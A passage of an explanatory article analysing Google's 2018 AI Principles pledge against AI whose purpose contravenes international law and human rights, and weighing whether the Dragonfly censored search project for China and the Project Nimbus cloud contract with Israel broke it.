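# Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

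## What did Google promise in 2018, and what did the words cover?

In June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, a set of rules for its own work on artificial intelligence. Seven of the rules were objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. A separate section, "AI applications we will not pursue", listed four kinds of AI that Google promised not to design or deploy. The last was "technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Critics later judged two projects against this clause: Dragonfly, a search engine that Google was developing for China, and Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel. Google removed the list in February 2025. The current *AI Principles* mention international law only to say that the company's oversight and due diligence should align with it.

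### Project Maven

The rules followed a dispute between Google and its employees over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone video. The military could use such analysis to improve the targeting of drone strikes, as Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. Gizmodo, a technology news site, revealed Google's part in March 2018. By 4 April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a protest letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the project. According to Fortune (2018), they also wanted a public, enforced policy "stating that neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". Gizmodo reported that about a dozen people resigned, though Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*,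 wrote of dozens. Management resisted at first but then chose not to renew the contract, as Nolan (2026) recalls in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

Google published the AI Principles on 7 June. The protest may have influenced their timing more than the decision to write them, since Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) dates the start of work on an ethical charter to 2017. The petitioners got less than they had asked for. Google ruled out AI for weapons, but Pichai promised in the announcement to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue.

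### The banned list

The list opens with the words "we will not design or deploy AI in the following application areas". In the numbered copy that the company issued as Google's *AI Principles*, the four areas are:

1. Technologies "that cause or are likely to cause overall harm". Faced with a material risk, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", and would add safety constraints.
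2. Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone to injure them.
3. Technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", whether they collect the information or only make use of it.
4. "Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights."

A line underneath adds that the list "may evolve" as Google's experience deepens, so the company never presented it as permanent.

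The item on overall harm allowed Google to build a risky technology if it expected enough good to come of it. The human rights clause had no such balancing test. On its face, it ruled out any technology whose purpose contravened the relevant principles, however much other people might benefit. But the ban could still cover very little, depending on the meaning of a few words in the clause.

The phrase "design or deploy" is fairly broad. It covers a prototype that Google builds but never releases, and a system that another firm designs and Google puts into service. It fits less well when a customer rents Google's computers and builds its own AI on them, because Google did not design that AI and may not have deployed it either. The promise also applies only to AI, which the principles do not define precisely.

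The ban applies to "technologies". Google did not promise to refuse particular customers or to stay out of countries whose governments abuse their citizens. A company can sell an ordinary product to such a government without breaking a rule about the kinds of product it makes.

The scope of the human rights clause depends mostly on the word "purpose". Under a purpose test, a reviewer judges a technology by what it is meant to do, not by how people use it or what results. Google used wider language elsewhere on the same page. The weapons item covers "principal purpose or implementation", so a tool with an innocent aim could still be banned because of how someone put it into practice. The item on overall harm covers effects. The human rights clause refers only to purpose. It is wider than the weapons item in one respect, because it omits the word "principal" and so might cover a secondary purpose.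 It also leaves open whose purpose matters. If the customer's purpose counts as well as the engineers', the clause covers much more.

The item on harm covers technologies "likely to cause" overall harm, but the human rights clause has no equivalent of "likely". Because the clause uses the word "contravenes", a reviewer has to find an actual conflict between a technology's purpose and a principle of international law or human rights.

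The pledge also covers only principles that are "widely accepted". The prohibitions of torture, slavery and genocide clearly qualify, but much of what matters for AI does not. Governments disagree, for example, about when police may scan the faces in a crowd and how long they may keep the pictures. In *How Good Are Google's New AI Ethics Principles* (2018), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, said that the application of many key principles to AI was "not at all settled", and that Google might be sidestepping the harder questions by committing only to the accepted principles.

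### Purpose and impact

It is also awkward to say that a company's product contravenes human rights law, because human rights treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights are agreements between states, which ratify them and are responsible for breaches. Google cannot become a party to them. International criminal law can reach individuals, including company executives, but it covers only the gravest acts. The clause is therefore best read by analogy, as a promise that Google would not build anything whose purpose is to do what international law forbids a state to do.

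The United Nations has a separate, nonbinding standard for companies, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which its Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, states keep their duty to protect people from abuse, and companies have their own responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, even where local law is weak. A company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights harm. It should also try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to its products or services through a customer or partner, even if it did not contribute to that harm.

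The method is human rights due diligence. The company works out whose rights its business may damage, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action helped, and reports publicly. If it has caused or contributed to harm, it should help put the harm right.

All of this concerns impact, and good intentions do not excuse harm. Within days of the announcement, two human rights scholars, McGregor and Ng (2018), contrasted this with Google's wording. In *Google's new principles on AI need to be better*, an article for The Conversation, they wrote that international standards "cover both the purpose and the effect" of what businesses do, and that technology can create risks even if nobody designed it to be harmful.

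Suppose, for example, that Google sells a general face-matching service. A customer uploads a photograph, and the software searches a collection of pictures for the same face. Newspapers use it to sort their archives, and charities use it to look for missing children. Then a police force with a record of jailing dissidents opens an account, runs the service on footage of a demonstration, and arrests the people it identifies.

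The service probably passes the purpose test, because matching faces contravenes no principle of international law and Google built the product for general use. The answer would change if Google made the police a special version, trained on protest footage and tied to a list of opposition members, because the product's purpose would then be persecution. One could also reach a different answer by treating the police force's purpose as the technology's purpose, but that would make the purpose test close to a test of use. The wording of the weapons item suggests that Google knew how to write a test of use when it wanted one.

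Under the UN Guiding Principles, even the ordinary version is a problem. Google could have found the police force's record before the sale and foreseen the harm. It should have refused the account, or limited and monitored how the police used it. Once the arrests began, it should have used whatever influence it had to stop them, and considered ending the contract if that failed.

The other items on the banned list might have ruled out the sale, but not reliably. Under the balancing test, Google could have weighed the benefit to thousands of newspapers and charities against the harm to a few hundred prisoners and decided to sell. The surveillance item fits the facts better, though a reviewer would first have to decide which norms are "internationally accepted".

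Google made a broader commitment elsewhere. In *Our ongoing commitment to human rights*, Walden (2022), the company's global head of human rights, wrote that Google had long been committed to respecting the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and its implementing treaties. That commitment didn't depend on a technology's purpose. But it was part of Google's general human rights programme, not its list of banned AI applications, and a promise to respect rights is less definite than a promise not to build something.

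### The objections of 2018

Much of the early criticism was friendly. EFF called the principles a good first step and recommended, with some caveats, that other technology companies consider adopting similar ones. Its main complaint was that without independent review, the public would have to rely on Google's "internal, secret processes" to learn whether the company was keeping its word.

In its response, *Google: New Guiding Principles on AI show progress*, ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, welcomed the human rights clause in principle but doubted its "concrete meaning". It argued that police can use the same technology in ways that are more or less compatible with human rights, and that a company may be more or less inclined to consider those alternatives. This is the weakness of the purpose test in the face-matching case. ARTICLE 19 also complained that the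 principles did not define AI and that Google had not explained how it would handle technology with both harmful and harmless uses. It wanted clear references to the international standards on expression and privacy. It found no guarantee in Google's accompanying white paper that the self-regulatory bodies mentioned there would be independent.

McGregor and Ng objected to the use of balancing in the first of the seven objectives, under which Google would proceed where the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". They argued that, on a human rights view, an AI system that helps many people at the expense of the rights of a few is unacceptable however large the benefit. This is right but incomplete, because human rights law has its own kind of weighing. A state may restrict privacy or expression if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate to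 a legitimate aim, which is a much stricter test than adding up benefits. On its face, the human rights clause is not open to the same objection. But the objective on social benefit applied to all of Google's AI, and a reviewer used to weighing benefits against risks might well do the same when applying the clause. McGregor and Ng asked for human rights impact assessments, independent oversight, and a way for injured people to bring a claim.

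In *Why Project Maven Is the Litmus Test For Google's New Principles*, published by Common Dreams, Amnesty International asked who decides what is "widely accepted". It noted that Google meant to let the Maven contract run until it expired in 2019. Amnesty argued that if the work contravened the new principles on human rights grounds, Google had no excuse for not cancelling it immediately, and if it did not, the principles must have fundamental loopholes. Google's announcement contained no exemption for existing contracts, though the company might have answered that it had written the rules for future work.

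### How Google judged its own projects

Pichai had tried to head off the charge of vagueness. The principles were "not theoretical concepts", he wrote, but "concrete standards" that would govern research and product development and affect business decisions. He also gave four factors for judging the likely uses of a technology:

- its primary purpose and likely use, including how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful one
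- whether it is unique or generally available
- whether it will have a significant impact
- whether Google is providing a general-purpose tool, integrating tools for a customer, or developing something custom

These factors partly answer ARTICLE 19's point because they cover likely use and adaptability, which the human rights clause omits. In the face-matching case, they would at least have required a reviewer to consider use by the police. But Google put them under its seventh objective, not in the banned list, and did not say how much weight each should carry. Two of them might have favoured the sale, since other firms offer face matching and the product was a general-purpose tool.

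Six months later, in a December 2018 progress post, Google described the principles as "intentionally high-level to allow flexibility", which is hard to reconcile with concrete standards. It offered a review procedure instead of definitions. A responsible innovation team, which included ethicists and human rights specialists, made the initial assessments. A group of senior experts advised, and a council of senior executives made the hardest decisions. By then, they had completed more than 100 reviews.

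By the time of Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update*, in 2019, hundreds of projects had come under review. Google wrote that it assessed each one against all the principles and considered how likely good and bad outcomes were. It described three cases: a paper on imitating voices, a repository for sharing AI components, and gender bias in Google Translate. The human rights clause was not the deciding issue in any of them. The update also recorded that Google had announced an external advisory council and then abandoned it, conceding that it "had not done enough consultation" on the expertise the council needed or the role it would play. The plan did not produce the independent body that EFF and others had wanted.

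Google's review procedure grew more elaborate. The company's one-page outline, *The AI Principles Review Process*, compared it to case law, in that each decision could serve as a precedent for later ones. Reviewers could draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to the *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020). Google explained in 2021 that a committee of four senior executives had to agree unanimously on custom AI deals in its cloud business.

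Google did consult outside experts on individual cases. When it developed a tool for recognising celebrities in film and television archives, it commissioned a human rights impact assessment from BSR, a non-profit that advises companies. BSR warned that customers could repurpose the tool for surveillance. Google then limited it to vetted media companies, defined "celebrity" narrowly, and let celebrities opt out. The tool's purpose clearly did not violate international law, so Google's reviewers went beyond the human rights clause by considering its impact, much as the UN Guiding Principles recommend.

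Other evidence suggests that Google read the banned list more loosely. The *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) includes a trial framework for the surveillance item. Reviewers were to examine the end use, then the user, then the possible safeguards, and acceptable surveillance had to meet the human rights tests of legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. Google applied the framework to Dynamic World, a dataset that maps land use from satellite images, and credited it with showing how "social benefit outweighs the potential for harm". Neither the surveillance item nor the human rights clause contains a balancing test, but Google's reviewers had added one for surveillance. Google appears to have published no comparable guidance on the human rights clause, so it is unclear whether reviewers treated that clause as absolute.

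Reviews more than doubled in 2023, to over 500, most of them on generative AI. In its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), Google listed government-related work and surveillance among the areas of particular focus, and said it was making the reviews part of its company-wide risk management system. Its list of banned AI applications still included the human rights clause.

### Refusals and their grounds

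A ban has a visible effect when a company turns something down because of it. Google did turn things down, and it explained several of those decisions.

| What Google held back | When | Ground it gave | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general face recognition service | 2018 | Unresolved "technology and policy questions" | Google, 2018 |
| Code and models for imitating voices | 2019 | Risk of "overall harm" | Google, 2019 |
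| A model from research on fooling deepfake detectors | 2020 | People could use it to evade detection | Google, 2020 |
| AI for judging creditworthiness | 2019 onwards | Conflict with the objective on unfair bias | Google, 2021 |
| Public release of Imagen, an image generator | 2022 | Social biases and harmful stereotypes | Google, 2022 |

The human rights clause is missing from the column of grounds, and no published refusal appears to be based on it. Google may have refused a project on that ground in private, since it described only a handful of the many hundreds of reviews it carried out. The face recognition decision is closest in substance, because the product was nearly the one in the invented case above, but Google did not link the decision to any item on the banned list.

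The other candidate is JEDI, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google announced on 8 October 2018 that it would not bid. Its statement, quoted by Fox Business in *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, gave two reasons: the company "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles", and parts of the contract lay outside its government certifications. Google did not name any item on the banned list. An Oman Observer report, *Google drops out of bidding for $10bn Pentagon data deal* (2018), noted that Google had cited its guidelines "without elaborating".

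The weapons item is at least as likely a reason as the human rights clause, because the customer was a defence department and Maven was a few months old. Google's doubt also seems to have been about how the Pentagon might use the service, not about the service's purpose. Google did not object to the whole contract. It said it would have offered "a compelling solution for portions of it" if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers, Android Central reported in *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and replaced it with a contract for several suppliers. Google won a place on the new contract in December 2022, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, while the human rights clause was still in force.

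## Did the Dragonfly search engine for China break the pledge?

Dragonfly was Google's code name for a search app that would follow the Chinese government's censorship rules. Google began work on it in secret in 2017 and was still developing it when it published the AI Principles in June 2018. Google never launched it, but the app's blacklist of search terms came close to what the human rights clause prohibited. Google's main defence was that it had only built a prototype, but it had promised not to "design or deploy" such technology.

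### What Google built

The Intercept, an American investigative news site, revealed the project on 1 August 2018 in *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine in China, Leaked Documents Reveal*. It reported that programmers had made a custom Android app that would block websites and search terms about human rights, democracy, religion and peaceful protest. The work sped up after Pichai met a senior Chinese official in December 2017. Later in August, The Intercept reported that the app would show no results for some queries and that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about the project.

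In September 2018, The Intercept's *Google China Prototype Links Searches to Phone Numbers* cited anonymous sources who described prototypes that connected each person's searches to their phone number. Google's blacklist included the Mandarin for "human rights", "student protest" and "Nobel Prize", and staff of a Chinese joint venture would be able to add to it. Google had also built a system to show air pollution figures from an unnamed source in Beijing. Jack Poulson, a Google research scientist who resigned over the project, later supported much of this under his own name in an essay for The Intercept. He wrote that employees had searched Google's source code and found a blacklist, the link to phone numbers and the air quality code.

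Google had run a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010. It withdrew after hackers attacked its systems, and also cited the Chinese government's efforts to limit free speech and block websites.

### Who invoked the AI Principles

Google's employees were the first to invoke Google's AI Principles over Dragonfly. More than 1,400 signed a letter in August 2018, by Human Rights Watch's count. The Intercept reported that the letter suggested a violation of the human rights clause, but the passage it quoted is mainly about procedure. The signatories wrote that Google had secretly decided to build Dragonfly and had continued after publishing the principles, which showed that "the Principles alone are not enough". They asked for an ethics review that included rank-and-file staff, an ombudsperson, and "ethical test cases".

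On 28 August, 14 organisations, including Amnesty International, EFF and ARTICLE 19, wrote to Pichai in a letter that Human Rights Watch published. They relied mostly on human rights in general, warning that Google could contribute to the Chinese government's violations or become complicit in them. They also quoted the pledge, alongside Google's code of conduct and its obligations to the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition of companies, rights groups and academics with its own rules on expression and privacy. They did not allege a breach, but wrote that Dragonfly raised "significant, unanswered questions" about whether Google was meeting these commitments.

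In a September letter to a Senate committee, quoted by TheBlaze (2018), Poulson said Dragonfly was "well underway" when the AI Principles came out. In his essay, published on 1 December, he presented the clause alongside the details of the blacklist and asked Google for "forthright answers".

More than 60 organisations made the most direct use of the clause on 11 December, in a letter to Pichai that Citizen Lab published as *Response to Google on Project Dragonfly, China, and Human Rights* (2018). They emphasised the words "design or deploy" and objected to Google's decision to build Dragonfly "in the first place". They also called the app "purpose-built to undermine the rights to freedom of expression and privacy". The Intercept (2018) reported that on the same day David Cicilline, a Democratic congressman, told Pichai at a House hearing that Dragonfly seemed "completely inconsistent" with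 the AI Principles, and quoted the clause.

Other opponents argued against Dragonfly without citing the pledge. A second staff letter appeared on 27 November with 36 names, according to *Google Employees Revolt Against Censored Search Engine for China* (Morris, 2018). The signatories objected to "technologies that aid the powerful in oppressing the vulnerable", in China or anywhere else, and argued that giving the Chinese government access to user data would make Google complicit in abuses. Human Rights in China's *“No” to a Google Search Engine with Chinese Characteristics* (2018) counted more than 700 signatures two weeks later. Six senators had also warned of complicity in August, and Vice President Mike Pence demanded in October that Google stop work on the app.

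Critics can argue complicity more easily than a breach of the pledge, which would require proving that Dragonfly's purpose contravened international law and human rights. Complicity, like the UN Guiding Principles, concerns the harm a company contributes to, whatever its product was for.

### Google's defence

For the first two weeks, Google refused to comment on "speculation about future plans". On 16 August, Pichai told a staff meeting that the project had been "in an exploration stage for quite a while now" and that Google was "not close to launching a search product in China", according to two people who spoke to The Intercept (2018).

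Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, answered the 14 organisations on 26 October in *Response from Google to letter from human rights groups* (2018). He wrote that the company had "built an internal product" to understand what Google search in China might look like, and that it "remains unclear" whether Google would or could launch it. He promised to consult GNI partners before any launch, and listed "our AI principles" among the commitments that guided the company's decisions. That may be the closest Google came to addressing the clause in public. The organisations replied in December that Google had still not explained how it reconciled designing such a product with its responsibility to respect human rights.

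Google's executives also argued that the app would do good. Pichai told senators in October that it could have "broad benefits", as Gallagher (2018) records in *Google China Censored Search Coverage*, an index of his reporting for The Intercept. According to Poulson, Pichai publicly argued that Google could answer "well over 99 percent" of queries without censoring them. Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, had made a similar argument to Poulson in private and compared Chinese surveillance to the secret warrants that American courts issue in foreign intelligence cases.

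At the December hearing, Pichai called Dragonfly an "internal effort" and repeated that Google had no plans to launch search in China. He conceded that more than 100 people had worked on it at one point, though The Intercept's sources put the number closer to 300. Cicilline asked him to rule out launching a tool for censorship or surveillance in China while Pichai was chief executive. According to E-Commerce Times, Pichai replied that Google had a duty "to explore possibilities to give users access to information" and called such access "an important human right". The Intercept's account of the hearing includes no answer from him on the clause.

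### Was it AI, and was censorship its purpose?

Google does not appear to have argued that Dragonfly fell outside the AI Principles, but it could have tried to. The pledge covered only AI. Google already used machine learning to rank search results, so a Google search engine as a whole would probably count as AI. Dragonfly's blacklist might not, because ordinary software can compare a query with a list of forbidden phrases.

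Google's critics have difficulty showing that Dragonfly broke the pledge, because the blacklist, whose purpose is plainly censorship, may not be AI on its own, and the whole app, which probably is AI, has the main purpose of answering searches. Their best argument is that the clause, unlike the weapons item, does not say "principal purpose". An AI search engine with a second, built-in purpose of hiding political information could therefore break the pledge, even if most of its answers were useful.

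The purpose of a blacklist that blocks all results for "human rights" is censorship, whatever Google's motive for building it. Google could reply that its own purpose was to reach Chinese users, and that the government would not let it in without a blacklist. But a hotel's fire doors are meant to stop fire even if the owner installed them only because the law required it. Google's engineers also wrote the blacklists and adapted the app to the government's demands, whereas in the ordinary face-matching case a company sells a general product that officials might later misuse.

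The figure of 99 percent doesn't settle whether Dragonfly broke the pledge, because most searches in any country are about things like the weather and football, and even severe political censorship would affect a small share of them. Pichai's argument also weighed the value of many ordinary searches against the loss of a few political ones, but the clause had no balancing test. Google had defended its earlier Chinese service, Google.cn, similarly, promising better results "for all but a handful of politically sensitive subjects". Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, later rejected that reasoning. In remarks quoted by Meyer (2018), he said that one could always argue that "a little bit is better than nothing", but that at some point a company had to refuse for moral reasons.

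### Expression and privacy

The obvious legal standard is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 states have ratified. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds, regardless of borders. States may restrict this freedom only when necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. It is hard to see how a ban on every result for "human rights" could meet this test, and false air quality readings would work against public health.

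China signed the covenant in 1998 but had not ratified it, so the Chinese government could deny that the treaty fully bound it. That doesn't help Google much, because the company had promised to follow "widely accepted" principles, not only those that bound the government of a particular market. Pichai had also told Congress that access to information was a human right.

The privacy charge is weaker under the purpose test. Article 17 of the covenant prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. Linking searches to phone numbers would have made it much easier for the police to identify someone who looked up a banned subject, but companies also use phone numbers for ordinary sign-ins. The published details don't establish that Google added the link so the government could watch people.

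Under the UN Guiding Principles the intention would matter much less, because Google could foresee the danger. Chinese law required companies to store users' data in the country and to help the security agencies. According to a media report that the organisations cited in December, Google's own reviewers had concluded that the company would be expected to function as part of an "authoritarian system of policing and surveillance". Google had been more careful when it defended Google.cn, promising to keep services that involved personal data, such as email, outside China.

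### Does a prototype count as "design"?

Pichai and Walker defended Google by pointing out that it had not launched Dragonfly. That meant Google had not deployed it, but the pledge also covered design, and Google had built a working app.

A more careful version of their defence is that the prototype was research. Pichai told Congress that Google had "explored what search would look like" in a country like China. A company may need to build something before knowing whether an acceptable version is possible, and the purpose of such an experiment would be to learn, not to censor. If the clause prohibited every such experiment, it might also prevent Google from studying how censorship works.

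The instructions to the team don't fit this account well. The Intercept reported that in July 2018, a month after Google published the AI Principles, search chief Ben Gomes told employees the app should be ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed", and that he was aiming for a release in six to nine months. The Intercept (2018) also reported that employees were told in late July to reach a "launch-ready state" so that the app could go out within weeks if Beijing approved. The two timetables differ, but in both the team was preparing a product for release.

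Dragonfly's early design work came before the June 2018 pledge and arguably broke no rule at the time. But Google kept developing the app for months after the pledge, which covered design. On the reported facts, that later work probably broke the pledge, because Google was customising an AI product to suppress political information. The least certain part of this argument is whether the pledge covered a blacklist that may have involved no AI of its own.

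### How the project ended

Google never announced a date on which it cancelled Dragonfly. *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (The Intercept, 2018) first reported its end on 17 December, six days after the House hearing. The Dragonfly team had been studying what people in China searched for, using data from 265.com, a Beijing-based website that Google owned. TechNode (2018), in a summary under the same headline, said engineers used the data to develop the blacklists. Members of Google's privacy team complained that the company had kept this data system secret from them. Google shut the system down, the engineers lost access to the data, and managers moved several groups of them to other work.

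Google's public statements came later and gave no reason. In March 2019 a spokesperson told the technology news site The Verge that there was "no work being undertaken on such a project" and that the team had moved on. Some employees doubted it. According to TechSpot (2019), they had counted about 900 changes to Dragonfly's code between December and February. Google dismissed this as "wholly inaccurate speculation". In June, at the annual meeting of Google's parent company, Alphabet, an employee presented a shareholder proposal for a human rights impact assessment of censored search in China. The proposal's supporters feared that work had not fully stopped, according to Open MIC's *Employees and Shareholders Join Forces at Alphabet Annual Meeting*.

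Google's clearest statement that it had ended Dragonfly came on 16 July 2019, when Karan Bhatia, its vice president for government affairs and public policy, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, asked whether Google had abandoned the project. Bhatia replied, "Yes, we have terminated that," according to the transcript Hawley's office published in *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019).

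The privacy dispute is the most likely immediate cause of Dragonfly's end, because it cut off data that the engineers needed, but that account rests on two anonymous sources. The protests also mattered, if only because employees' leaks had made the secret project public and brought Pichai before Congress. Search Engine Land's *Google’s Chinese search project ‘Dragonfly’ ends (for now)* credited both internal and external pressure. Google may also have had a commercial reason, since it needed Beijing's approval and the US-China trade war had slowed the negotiations.

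None of these accounts credits the human rights clause with ending Dragonfly. If Google had decided that the clause prohibited censored search, it could have ruled out such a product for as long as the AI Principles stood. A spokesperson was asked in July 2019 whether "terminated" meant that Google would never launch a censored search engine in China, and would say only that it had "no plans to launch Search in China", according to BuzzFeed News' *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has “Terminated”...* (2019).

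## Did the Project Nimbus contract with Israel break the pledge?

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its military. Google signed it in 2021, while the human rights clause was in force. Much of what Google sells through Nimbus is the same software it sells to other customers, unlike Dragonfly, which it had adapted to one government's censorship rules. On the public evidence, Nimbus probably did not break the clause as Google worded it. The contract is much harder to reconcile with the UN Guiding Principles, which Google says it follows.

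### What Google sold, and to whom

Israel's Finance Ministry said in 2021 that Nimbus would serve the country's "defense establishment" as well as civilian departments. The customers include the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet, the domestic intelligence service. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* also lists Israel Aerospace Industries, a state-owned weapons maker, and the Israel Land Authority, whose duties include distributing land in the occupied West Bank. *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (Biddle, 2024) reports that some customers had no choice of supplier.

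Google supplied data storage, videoconferencing and AI that detects objects in images and videos, according to The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*. Training materials that leaked in 2022 showed that Israeli departments, including the Ministry of Defense, could use all of Google Cloud's AI tools. The tools included face detection, object tracking and "sentiment analysis", which tries to infer people's feelings from what they write or say (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*).

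Google expected the Ministry of Defense to be its largest source of revenue from the deal. The New York Times reported a forecast of $525 million from the ministry between 2021 and 2028, compared with $208 million from the rest of the central government. Google expected $1.26 billion over seven years with local governments and some health care providers included. It also estimated internally that it might earn $3.3 billion in total from a cloud data centre in Israel between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and private companies.

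### What Google knew before it signed

In January 2021, about three months before Google won the contract, its staff warned the executives of its cloud business in a confidential assessment that its services could contribute to human rights violations, including by Israel in the West Bank. The staff also warned that Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software, The Intercept reported. Google could not restrict the kinds of information or services that the government moved to its cloud, even for the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet. Customers could use the services for any purpose that did not violate the law applying to them, and Israeli law would govern the contract.

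Google had hired the consultancy BSR to vet the deal. BSR recommended that Google withhold AI and machine learning from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers, as it had done in other countries, and check that customers were using the services as intended. BSR also recommended writing the AI Principles into the contract, which would have bound Israel to rules Google had set for its own conduct. Google did not withhold the technology, and the Israeli government left the principles out of the contract.

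A Google lawyer told executives in December 2020 that the company would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", which could change them unilaterally. According to a later internal report, Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, with "limited ability for Google to walk away". Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to approve the bid personally, knowing the risks.

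These files show that Google foresaw the danger that it might help someone violate human rights, and that its own advisers had proposed a way to reduce that danger. They do not show that Google intended to help with any violations, and its staff had asked the business to obtain further assurances against them.

### Google's defence

Google has given much the same defence for years. It says Nimbus is for government ministries using its commercial cloud, not for highly sensitive or classified work, or for military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". It also says the ministries must follow its terms of service and Google Cloud's Acceptable Use Policy, which prohibits violating other people's legal rights and causing serious harm.

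Kent Walker relied on the same two points when an employee asked him about the AI Principles at a staff meeting on 30 October 2024. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) says the question covered several items on the banned list, including the human rights clause. Walker answered that the contract was "designed and directed at our public cloud work", not at classified military information, and that Google's usual policies applied to everything on its public cloud. He did not say how Google had interpreted the clause.

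The first part of this defence excludes less than it seems to, because a defence ministry can run a great deal of unclassified work on a commercial cloud. In its files, Google anticipated such work from both Israel's defence ministry and Shin Bet. A separate contract for classified work, code-named Natrolite, also appears in the files, but Google would not tell The Intercept whether the company was involved. Google also planned a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information withheld from the rest of the company and take part in drills with security agencies.

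The second part conflicts with the Israeli government's account. A 63-page overview on its contracting website says that Israel adjusted the suppliers' service agreements and that the adjusted terms "are the only terms that shall apply". It also says the government "may make any use of any service" in the supplier's catalogue. The Finance Ministry told The Intercept that the adjusted terms were confidential. Google's spokesperson repeated that the company's policies governed the contract but would not discuss the adjusted terms.

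In October 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to their investigation, the contract barred Google and Amazon from cutting off or restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use broke their terms of service. A company that restricted Israel's use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. The New York Times had earlier reported, based on Google's files, that Google could suspend customers who broke its rules. The later account is probably more reliable on this point because the journalists had the finished contract, but Google has declined to say which of Israel's demands it accepted.

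The documents also described a secret code, which became known as the "winking mechanism" through *Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret 'wink' to sidestep legal orders* (Davies and Abraham, 2025). If a foreign court ordered Google to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell Israel, Google would pay the Israeli government a sum based on the dialling code of the court's country, within 24 hours of handing over the data. The payment would be 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). If identifying the country would reveal too much, Google would pay 100,000 shekels instead.

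Google said the idea that it would evade its legal obligations was "categorically wrong", and Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that Israel made companies break the law "baseless". Neither Google nor Amazon answered when asked whether they had ever used the code. If the documents are genuine, the code's inclusion in the contract is still evidence against Google's claim that Nimbus is an ordinary cloud deal under ordinary rules.

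### The CloudEx complaint

A former Google employee made a more specific allegation in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor protection laws. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) made the complaint public in February 2026.

In July 2024, someone with an Israeli military email address asked Google's cloud support staff for help because Gemini, the company's family of AI models, sometimes failed to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The person's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company that the complaint describes as a military contractor. Google's staff offered suggestions and ran internal tests, and the user later said the problem had resolved itself. The whistleblower alleges that this work contradicted AI policies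 Google had included in federal filings, and that the company therefore misled investors.

Google replied that it had answered "a general use question" with standard help desk information, and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, which it said made meaningful use impossible. That last claim is doubtful. The Post found that Google's video analysis service charges 15 cents a minute to track objects after the first 1,000 minutes. At that price, $200 would pay for about 22 hours of footage beyond the free allowance, though the request concerned Gemini, which may have been priced differently.

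The complaint links the footage to Gaza, but The Jerusalem Post noted that the complaint gave no specific evidence of a link. The Washington Post's report also does not establish that the account belonged to Nimbus. As reported, the complaint rests mainly on the weapons and surveillance items in the banned list. That makes sense, because armies may lawfully use software to find enemy soldiers and vehicles, so helping them do this might breach Google's promise about weapons without contravening international law.

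### Whose purpose counts?

Whether Nimbus broke the human rights clause depends on which purpose a reviewer considers: that of the technology, the contract, or the customer's use of the service that Google knows about. Only the period before 4 February 2025 counts, because Google removed the ban on that date.

The technology is the easiest to reconcile with the pledge, because Google designed it for general sale, as in the earlier example of the face-matching service. Object detection can count cars at a junction, and cloud storage can hold hospital records or intercepted phone calls. The secret code is a harder case, because Google would have adopted it specifically for Israel and it could obstruct a foreign investigation into human rights abuses. But the pledge did not cover the code, which is a payment arrangement and involves no AI.

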